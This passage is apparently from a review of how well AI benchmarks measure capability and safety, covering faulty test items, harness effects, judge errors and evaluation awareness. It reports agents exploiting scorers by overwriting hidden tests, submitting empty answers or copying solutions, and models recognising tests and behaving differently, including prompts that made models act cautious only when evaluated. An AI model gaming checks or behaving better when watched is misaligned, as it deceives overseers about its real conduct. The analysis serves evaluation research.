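The comparison of closed and open models is a useful check on the method. The closed models passed 77.6% of items and the open ones 50.7%, but the test flagged no items, so a large difference in overall safety doesn't by itself trigger it.

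The two tests make it hard to interpret HarmBench's total as a measure of a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. A model that fails every copyright item and passes all the others scores 75%, as does a model that passes every copyright item and fails a third of the others. Most people would be far more worried about the second model. HELM Safety then averages this total with scores from three datasets that barely separate the models. The overall score can still rank models roughly, but a difference between two models' scores doesn't show which kind of request they handle differently. The item-level comparisons by Desai and colleagues also assumed one trait per benchmark, an assumption HarmBench apparently violates.

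### Capability factors and model size

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) applied factor analysis to the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM. Three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning, together explained 82% of the variance. They took this as evidence that language model capabilities are not one thing, partly because training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling.

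The factor analysis fit the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and report that a Bayesian method, which works better with small samples, gave similar factors.

A bigger problem with the reasoning factor is that two models account for nearly 80% of the variation in its scores. These closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58, while the other 27 all fall between −0.60 and 1.04. "Reasoning" may therefore be a name for whatever these two models did better than the rest. The Bayesian analysis can't rule this out because it used the same 29 models.

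TruthfulQA and BBQ have the highest loadings on the reasoning factor, ahead of the mathematics tests. Burnell and colleagues suggest that both require a model to work out an answer instead of relying on a stored association. If so, two tests that other researchers count as safety benchmarks are among the best measures of reasoning in the set. It is at least as plausible that the loadings are high because only the two OpenAI models in the sample were good enough to do well on all of these tasks.

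All three factors also correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.49 for language modelling and 0.51 for reasoning, so a factor may only reflect model size. Suppose that reading and arithmetic are entirely separate skills, but both improve as developers build larger models. Scores on the two will rise together across a sample that runs from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters. Factor analysis will then find a common factor, even though skill at one doesn't predict skill at the other among models of the same size. This is less of a problem in human intelligence research, because people vary much less in size than these models do.

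Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to deal with this by including model size in the analysis. He used 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles about logic, language and common sense. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he removed the effect of size. Size therefore explains part of why the scores rise together, but much of the correlation remains.

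His "structured capabilities model" makes two changes to ordinary factor analysis. It lets size influence each factor, and it allows for the S-shaped way in which scores improve, slowly near the guessing level, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. For the second change, he transforms each score to log[(score − *c*) / (1 − score)], where *c* is the share of questions a model would get right by guessing. These are the results for the largest factors, with their shares of the variance that the factors explain:

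| Analysis | Largest factors | *R*² with size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed scores only | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed scores and size | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

In the ordinary analysis, one factor dominates and is related to model size. Kearns concludes that this factor is an illusory proxy for size and that his statistical model recovers more meaningful capabilities. One covers tasks such as counting objects and reading dates. Another covers sarcasm, causal judgement and logical deduction. A third covers tasks that require keeping track of several steps, and it appears mainly in the largest models.

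The table doesn't support the whole conclusion. The dominant factor disappears when he transforms the scores, before he adds size, and adding size hardly changes the factors' shares. Size does improve the fit on statistics that account for the number of parameters, but that only confirms that size helps explain the scores. The three new factors are about as closely related to size as the old one was. "Illusory" is also too strong a word for the old factor, since size doesn't explain 53% of its variation. It could be a real general ability that larger models tend to have more of.

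The three capabilities may also partly be levels of difficulty. Each begins to rise at a larger model size than the one before, as expected if the tasks formed easy, medium and hard groups.

Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. He fitted the prediction to the bottom 80% of scores on that task and tested it on the top 20%. The mean squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method based on principal components and 3.561 for model size alone. The difference between the first two isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, temporal sequences. But other benchmark scores clearly predict performance much better than size does, so whatever the factors are, they reflect more than size.

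The capabilities score in *Safetywashing* also summarizes whatever rises together across models, so a safety benchmark that correlates with it may depend on reasoning, on knowledge, or on something else that comes with scale. Kearns included no safety benchmarks, and nobody appears to have applied his method to them.

### Related models and the names of factors

These methods come from research on people, where a study can draw a large random sample of test-takers who answer independently. Kearns points out that language models do not form such a sample. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the population changes so fast that a factor found one year may not appear the next.

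Many of the models are also closely related. The 192 in the August study include 36 from Alibaba's Qwen line and two entries that appear to be the same model under different names. In the audit of HELM Safety, some models appear twice with different settings, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended thinking. As in the correlation studies, the evidence is therefore weaker than it would be with the same number of unrelated models.

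This can make extra traits look better established than they are. A trait that captures only the habits of one developer's models will still help predict hidden answers if other answers from the same family remain visible. Stewart and colleagues split the data by individual answer, so every model contributed to both the fitting and the test. A stricter test would leave out whole families and check whether the same three traits explain their answers. Ilić and Gignac took a different precaution in their 2024 factor analysis, which Kearns discusses. They cut 3,862 leaderboard models to 591 to remove near-duplicates and still found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance.

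Small samples also make it hard to estimate how well each item discriminates between models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models in half and picked the 25 most discriminating items in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Statistical priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68% and 76%. Even these figures are probably too high, because a random split puts models from the same family in both halves.

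Even when a factor passes these checks, researchers have to name it themselves, by looking at the benchmarks that load on it and deciding what they have in common. Burnell and colleagues call this somewhat subjective, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the names they chose summarise the loadings and aren't necessarily validated constructs. Someone who looked first at how the benchmarks were scored might have named those factors "language model judge", "trained classifier" and "string matching".

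Experiments can provide better evidence for a trait's name than more correlations can. One by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows that HarmBench scores respond to caution, although they ran it to see whether they could detect models that behave unusually well during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This raised the models' trait values on HarmBench's standard requests by a median of 1.69, enough to multiply the odds of refusing by about five on an item with a discrimination of 1.

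When the instruction applied only to a model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the trait value rose by much less, between 0.24 and 0.35. But the pattern of answers became odd, with refusals on items that such a model would normally fail. A statistical test for improbable patterns flagged 90% of the models with the single-category instruction and 97% of those with the trigger phrase, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. These models were following a prompt, and a model trained to hide its behaviour might be harder to detect.

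The same instruction could test the factors. If refusal strictness is a real trait and the factors are named correctly, asking a model to be more cautious should raise its scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, lower its score on OR-Bench-Hard, and leave its TruthfulQA score roughly unchanged. Do-Not-Answer would give the most informative result, because it is a refusal test that the factor analysis grouped with truthfulness.

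## Faulty items, scorers and test set-ups

Correlations and factor analyses assume that every pass and fail was scored correctly. If a scorer rejects a correct answer, that error enters the analysis. Other auditors therefore read the benchmark's items, rerun its scorer and look at what the models did.

A scorer that makes random mistakes adds noise, which makes the scores less reliable, but they still measure the same thing. If the scorer rewards something else, such as having seen the solution before, the scores measure a different construct, and adding more items of the same kind won't fix that.

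### Coding tests that reject correct fixes

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from an open-source Python project, asks it to change the code, and checks the result with hidden tests. Many problems in the original 2023 version were faulty, so OpenAI worked with software engineers to review 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

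OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether failures on the benchmark were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they flagged. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

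That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model had struggled with. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362.

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow. One set imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests were too wide. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check two others that the project's developers fixed at the same time. The remaining seven had other faults.

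A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score about 84%, so a leading model at 80.9% had little room left for genuine improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model scoring 30% fails such a problem along with many others, but near the top of the ranking the problem rewards knowledge of the project's history over skill at fixing bugs.

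This is an effect of contamination, so OpenAI also tested for contamination directly. GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem over 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they could only have memorised. All three did so for some problems. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the exact correction. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model had memorised or how many points this added to its score.

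OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find faults that the filter had missed.

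The highest-scoring model passed 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, because it failed fewer than 20% of all tasks. Some of the faults make tasks easier. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Correcting SWE-bench Pro could therefore raise or lower a model's score.

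### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath consists of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the page for the original version, announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that 42% of problems had errors.

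According to the FrontierMath changelog, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems because of errors. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 of 300 problems and removed 5. In Tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7. The share affected was similar in both parts, at 43% and 38%.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* relays a statement from Epoch that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. This is what one would expect from wrong reference answers, which deny credit to any model that solves the problem. Earlier comparisons between models probably hold up reasonably well, but the old scores understated how much of this mathematics the models could do.

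A wrong reference answer can also help detect contamination, because a model that gives the same wrong answer may have been trained on it. This check would be useful for FrontierMath, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Even if every item is sound, the score depends on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported these results for the same model on the same day:

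| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which condenses a long history so the model can continue. OpenAI designed these features for its own models.

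The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best result from each harness, so it also mixes two levels of reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run, so small differences within a column, such as 98.4% against 99.9%, mean very little.

Astra's 62.7% can be compared with other models' scores on the Standard harness. Its 99.9% supports the claim that it can solve nearly all of these games when it has OpenAI's memory features. Many people instead compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. The score on the Standard harness still rose greatly, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

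OpenAI had complained about the harness before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

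ARC Prize uses a minimal harness because it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build tools around it. In one test described by The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but a much weaker one against general memory features, especially since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking. Still, ARC Prize can reasonably make note-taking part of the construct, as long as people don't read a low score as an inability to learn the games.

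*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents that operate computers, which can appear capable or incapable depending on the software around them. Publishing the test set-up with the score takes very little effort and would prevent many of these mistakes.

### Passing without doing the task

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has two main requirements. The first, task validity, is that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the scorer awards a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task. A third part of the checklist covers how benchmark makers report results and limitations.

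They drew up the checklist from 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier criticism and their own experience, then applied it to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Experiments showed how much some of the faults mattered. The table also includes CVE-Bench, which they repaired separately:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
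| SWE-Lancer, programming | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests don't vary the shape or memory layout of the inputs | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | Scorer accepts irrelevant text and some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low for one agent |
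| CVE-Bench, hacking | Scorer counts an attack command that may never have run | 32.5 points too high |

The figures for τ-bench and SWE-Lancer show what an agent could score by exploiting each benchmark's fault. They don't show that published results were inflated by that much, although the do-nothing agent beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%. The KernelBench figure is more direct evidence of inflation, because Zhu and colleagues re-examined code that an AI system had already produced.

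The 28-point loss on OSWorld looks like a maximum. Website changes broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), so the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

Zhu and colleagues also cite a study in which agents passed 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct fix. OpenAI's audit was poorly suited to finding such cases because it started with problems that a model often failed. Checking failures is a good way to find tests that reject correct work, but finding tests that accept incorrect work requires checking passes as well.

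In other cases, the environment confirms an action that it hasn't carried out. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a MedAgentBench task in which the agent is told that a medical record has been changed, although no code makes the change. The scorer checks the agent's message, so a pass shows that the agent can write the right request, but not that it can update a record and confirm the result. Automated checks could catch some of these faults before a benchmark is released. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool built for this purpose.

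### Shortcuts that agents actually took

A shortcut inflates a score only if an agent uses it and gets credit. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, a procedure that checks for both. It first establishes what the task was meant to test and which information the agent wasn't supposed to have. It then searches the record of the run for possible shortcuts, and a language model, GPT-5.5, judges whether the agent used one and whether that affected the score. The last step checks that the evidence the model cites exists in the records.

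In one AutoLab task, for example, the agent had to design an efficient method for sorting numbers. It submitted a published optimal design and received full marks, but the record contained no independent search for a solution. The score therefore doesn't show that the agent could have found the design itself, although looking up a known answer is sensible in most jobs.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. They found misleading scores in 67.0% of the runs from Frontier Science, a set of science problems, and 66.7% of those from AutoLab. No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and five sets of runs, four of them from internal test suites, had no misleading scores. For five of the public benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, the team audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so the percentages for those benchmarks don't measure how common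 misleading scores are overall.

The Frontier Science figure is a share of the 494 runs that passed, out of 960 in total, because the audit covered only passing runs. GPT-5.5 passed 59% of its runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi-k2.6 passed 44%. Without the passes that HackDetect flagged, mostly for copying from the source paper, these rates fall to about 21% and 13%. Some of the flagged runs might have succeeded anyway, so the true rates could be higher.

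GPT-5.5 stays ahead either way, but the problems were supposed to test scientific reasoning, and the original scores mostly measured the ability to find and copy a paper. A fault can therefore change what a benchmark measures without changing the ranking, so comparing rankings across benchmarks would not necessarily reveal it.

Shao and colleagues measure inflation by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it. In five cases the difference ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from WildClawBench, where an empty submission got full marks. These are selected examples, not averages. Two come from another team's report on building a benchmark, and one from a test that Shao and colleagues constructed to expose a weakness.

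The 0.447 figure for Frontier Science is also less certain than it looks. It is the difference between the average score for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the other runs (0.403). Shao and colleagues describe it as a comparison on the same tasks, but agents that found the paper may also have differed from the others in other ways. Rerunning the same agents with the paper blocked would provide stronger evidence.

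### When the judge makes mistakes

HackDetect uses a language model as a judge, so its results contain errors too. Shao and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 53 Frontier Science runs. It caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine ones. It did not flag the other three, which were answers from memory.

These error rates allow a rough correction. If *t* is the true share of copied solutions, the judge should flag

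0.76*t* + 0.17(1 − *t*)

of the runs. Setting this equal to the observed 0.67 gives *t* ≈ 0.84. The correction is very uncertain because the second error rate comes from only 12 runs, but it suggests that the audit may have undercounted.

A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes for every model usually distorts the gaps between models' scores more than their ranking. Mistakes that depend on how a model writes are worse, because they can reverse the ranking. Suppose that model A responds safely to 90% of harmful requests and model B to 88%, and the judge marks every safe response as safe. It also marks 10% of A's unsafe responses as safe, but 40% of B's, because B surrounds them with warnings. A then scores 91% and B scores 92.8%, so the less safe model ranks first.

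Testing more prompts would only make that wrong ranking more precise. Benchmark makers need to report the judge's errors separately for each model and for safe and unsafe responses, because a single agreement rate, such as the 86.4% for MASK, doesn't show whether the mistakes favour one model.

### Why safety benchmarks are harder to check

None of these audits gives an error rate for the items in a safety benchmark. CVE-Bench comes closest, but it is a dangerous-capability test, and its faults made agents look more dangerous than they were. Some individual faults in safety benchmarks are known, such as the bias-test prompt that told models to ignore protected characteristics and the R-Judge scoring fault reported in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. Several things make faults in safety benchmarks harder to find, so the lack of an error rate is not evidence that these benchmarks have fewer faults.

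Saturated datasets, such as the three in HELM Safety, leave few failures to investigate, and a faulty item that accepts an unsafe response looks like another success. Broken environments can also make an agent look safer than it is. If a website in a test stops working, an agent that tries to leak a password through it may get credit for keeping the password secret.

Engineers can run a rejected fix to see whether it works, but a disputed safety label can't be checked this way. An audit of a safety benchmark would have to separate clear mistakes, such as duplicate prompts or labels that contradict the benchmark's own rules, from disagreements about the rules.

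Contamination is also harder to detect in safety benchmarks. A model that recites a specific code change has almost certainly seen it, but a refusal looks much the same whether the model memorised the prompt or understood the danger. Training on public test prompts could therefore raise a safety score without making the model safer on new prompts. Because many safety datasets reuse older prompts, it could raise several scores at once.

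The best check for leakage is to compare public prompts with new, private ones of similar difficulty. ARC Prize does something like this by tracking the gap between its public and semi-private tasks, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign of leakage. Whether leakage narrows or widens the gap depends on which set is easier. In ARC-AGI-3 the semi-private games are easier, so leakage from them should widen the gap. Makers of safety benchmarks would need to measure the difficulty of both sets before interpreting a difference in scores.

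## Benchmark scores compared with outside behaviour

A benchmark can have sound items and an accurate scorer and still poorly predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Only criterion evidence can show how well it predicts that behaviour, and the expert reviews found very little such evidence.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a July 2026 study of four agent safety benchmarks, Wang, Han and colleagues examined whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and says which were unsafe. InjecAgent, AgentDojo and AgentHarm test how the model itself behaves as an agent. The team ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but only five have results for AgentDojo, so the main findings concern R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

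### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's headline score has a problem that needs no outside data to find. The benchmark contains 571 records, of which 301 are unsafe and 270 harmless. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of the unsafe records that it catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

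A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its precision is *p*, the share of records that are unsafe, which is 301/571 or 0.527. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690

Five of the 21 models with usable results scored below this, between 0.30 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues write that all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones, but Claude 3 Haiku barely does better than guessing. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.51, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

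F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a harmless record, so very different judges can get the same score. The approximate values in this table follow from the published figures:

| Judge | Harmless records recognised | Unsafe records caught | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | About 100% | About 0.70 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 97% | About 55% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
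| Mistral Nemo | 80% | About 46% | About 0.56 | 0.63 |

Llama 3.1 8B labels nearly everything unsafe, yet it scores the same as o3-mini, which almost never raises a false alarm. A developer choosing a model to monitor other agents would care a great deal about that difference.

As with TruthfulQA, whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on the score used. Across 20 models, F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with the knowledge test MMLU, while the share of harmless records recognised as harmless has a correlation of only 0.16.

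### A trade-off that disappeared

Among the first seven models the team tested, safety scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64. Models that recognised more of the harmless records in R-Judge tended to complete more of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. A trade-off could have explained this, with more suspicious models refusing more harmful tasks but also raising more false alarms.

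With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would do so about as often. The +0.02 figure is also imprecise, because leaving out a single developer's models can move it to anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39. Even so, the trade-off no longer has any support, and the result shows how easily a sample of seven models can suggest a relationship that a larger sample doesn't support.

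The benchmarks still rank the 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B is the safest on AgentHarm, the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, and close to the bottom on InjecAgent. Random halves of each benchmark agree closely (at least 0.96 after correcting for their shorter length), so inconsistent items don't explain the differences. One agent safety score is therefore a poor substitute for another, as in the 12-model comparison by Li, Fung and colleagues.

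Some of the scores also depend on how the evaluator counts invalid responses. Only 116 of Llama 3.1 8B's 300 InjecAgent responses were valid, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Counting the invalid responses as successful attacks lowers the figure to 12%, and counting them as safe raises it to 74%.

### Three outside checks

Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with three measures outside the four benchmarks. The first is success on 40 multi-step tasks from τ²-bench, set in a simulated retail business. The second is how often a model avoids misconduct in 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone or leak information. The third is resistance to jailbreaks, measured with 50 harmful requests in three published jailbreak templates.

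All three measures are themselves tests, and none of them estimates harm in real use. They are still useful for checking whether a benchmark score is related to behaviour beyond the benchmark's own items.

The team first looked at capability, which they measured by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They later repeated two of the comparisons on a larger panel that included newer models:

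| Outside measure | Correlation with capability, 2024–25 models | Larger panel |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | +0.60 (20 models) | Not repeated |
| Avoiding misconduct | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

The correlation of −0.44 is too uncertain to show that more knowledgeable models behave worse. Its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09, and the interval for the larger panel runs from −0.54 to +0.22. The larger panel includes the original models, and the 19 new ones alone give a correlation of +0.07. For jailbreaks, the interval on the larger panel is +0.03 to +0.60. Chance could explain the change in each correlation between panels, so the two columns aren't evidence of a trend.

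The evidence for a contrast between task success and misconduct is firmer. Across the 20 models with both results, their correlations with knowledge scores differ by 1.00, with an interval of 0.49 to 1.48. In this group, knowledge scores were much more positively correlated with task success than with good behaviour.

Models with similar knowledge scores can also behave very differently. On a scale where 1 means no misconduct, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19, although their capability scores were close. The correlation between capability and avoiding misconduct was positive among OpenAI's models and negative among Mistral's, though there were only four to eight models from each developer. Similarly, the MASK results differed more between developers than between model sizes.

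The team next used partial correlations to test whether the safety benchmarks add anything to the knowledge scores. The most notable result was a correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so this is convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but not that it measures safety in general.

AgentHarm's scoring makes the result harder to interpret. The safety score is 1 minus the share of each harmful task's grading criteria that the agent met, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. This could have produced a misleading correlation if less capable agents also did well on the jailbreak test. When the team used the models' refusal rate instead, the correlation fell only slightly, to +0.67, so failed attempts at harm are probably not the main explanation.

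A bigger worry is that two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the correlation would drop to +0.46 and its already wide interval would include zero.

The other eight adjusted correlations between three safety benchmarks and the three outside measures range from −0.23 to +0.37, and none is statistically significant. With 18 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62, so these results are weak evidence that the benchmarks add nothing. Some results also depend on the scoring rule. On the 18 models with complete results, R-Judge's adjusted correlation with avoiding misconduct is +0.41 when R-Judge is scored by the share of harmless records recognised and −0.46 when it is scored by the share of unsafe records caught.

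Wang and colleagues describe all these analyses as exploratory. They wrote down their hypotheses before each stage, but no independent party recorded the dates, and they planned the later stages after seeing the earlier results. They also ran each model only once per test. I trust the arithmetic about F1 completely and the disagreement between rankings mostly, but I have very little trust in the individual correlations with outside behaviour until someone replicates them.

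### Models that recognise a test

A model in a fictional blackmail scenario may detect that the scenario is fictional. Researchers call the ability to detect a test "evaluation awareness". A test score is weaker evidence of behaviour in deployment if the model can distinguish testing from deployment and also acts differently in the two. Researchers have much better evidence that models can make this distinction than that they act differently.

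The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript comes from one. In 2025, Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 transcripts and nine leading models. The best model distinguished test transcripts from the others with an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method with 746 newer transcripts and chose the best questions for each model separately. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models. These results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions differ.

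*EvalDetectBench* also found that models were partly responding to writing style. Every judge rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more natural than those written by other models, and the identity of the model that wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. Researchers who compare tests written by one model with conversations written by another could therefore mistake a difference in style for recognition of a test.

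GPT-5.2 distinguished tests from real use even more clearly in a study by OpenAI researchers, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). When asked to classify its own conversations, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

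Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows what it can work out when prompted, but a model that never considers the question unprompted may behave no differently in a test than in real use. Researchers therefore also search a model's written reasoning for remarks that it is probably in a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of runs on tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Williams and colleagues found such remarks in 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's responses to two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

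These rates are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that in most of the developers' safety tests, the model Beam remarked on being tested about as rarely as it did in real use, but it warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware.

A third method looks for a difference between test and deployment prompts in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this signal grew steadily with size across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier separated the two kinds of prompt in all six models studied, with an AUC above 0.7. These results show that the information is present, but not that it affects the model's behaviour.

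Measures of evaluation awareness also have a construct validity problem. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared different measures in open models and found that only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant. Calling a model "highly evaluation-aware" may therefore mean very little without stating how its awareness was measured.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

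The best evidence comes from experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises several. In one, researchers altered the internal signal for being tested, and safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In another, researchers added or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning, and the rate of covert actions changed.

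In most observational results, models behave more safely when they show awareness of being tested. One example comes from *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 39% of those in which it did not. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they voiced suspicion. If the suspicion caused the difference, the benchmark would understate how often these models act unsafely in real use.

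But the comparison can't establish that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The most blatant hazards are probably both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse, which would produce the same pattern even if awareness had no effect. A model can also recognise a test without knowing which response the examiners want. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

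Models' ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem for some tests than for others. A model can't solve a hard mathematics problem just by recognising that it comes from a benchmark, although it might look for a way to cheat. A safety test usually measures what a model chooses to do, and the model can choose differently when it believes that nobody will get hurt or that someone is watching. In a dangerous-capability test, the main concern is that a model might deliberately do badly, which makes low scores harder to trust than high ones.

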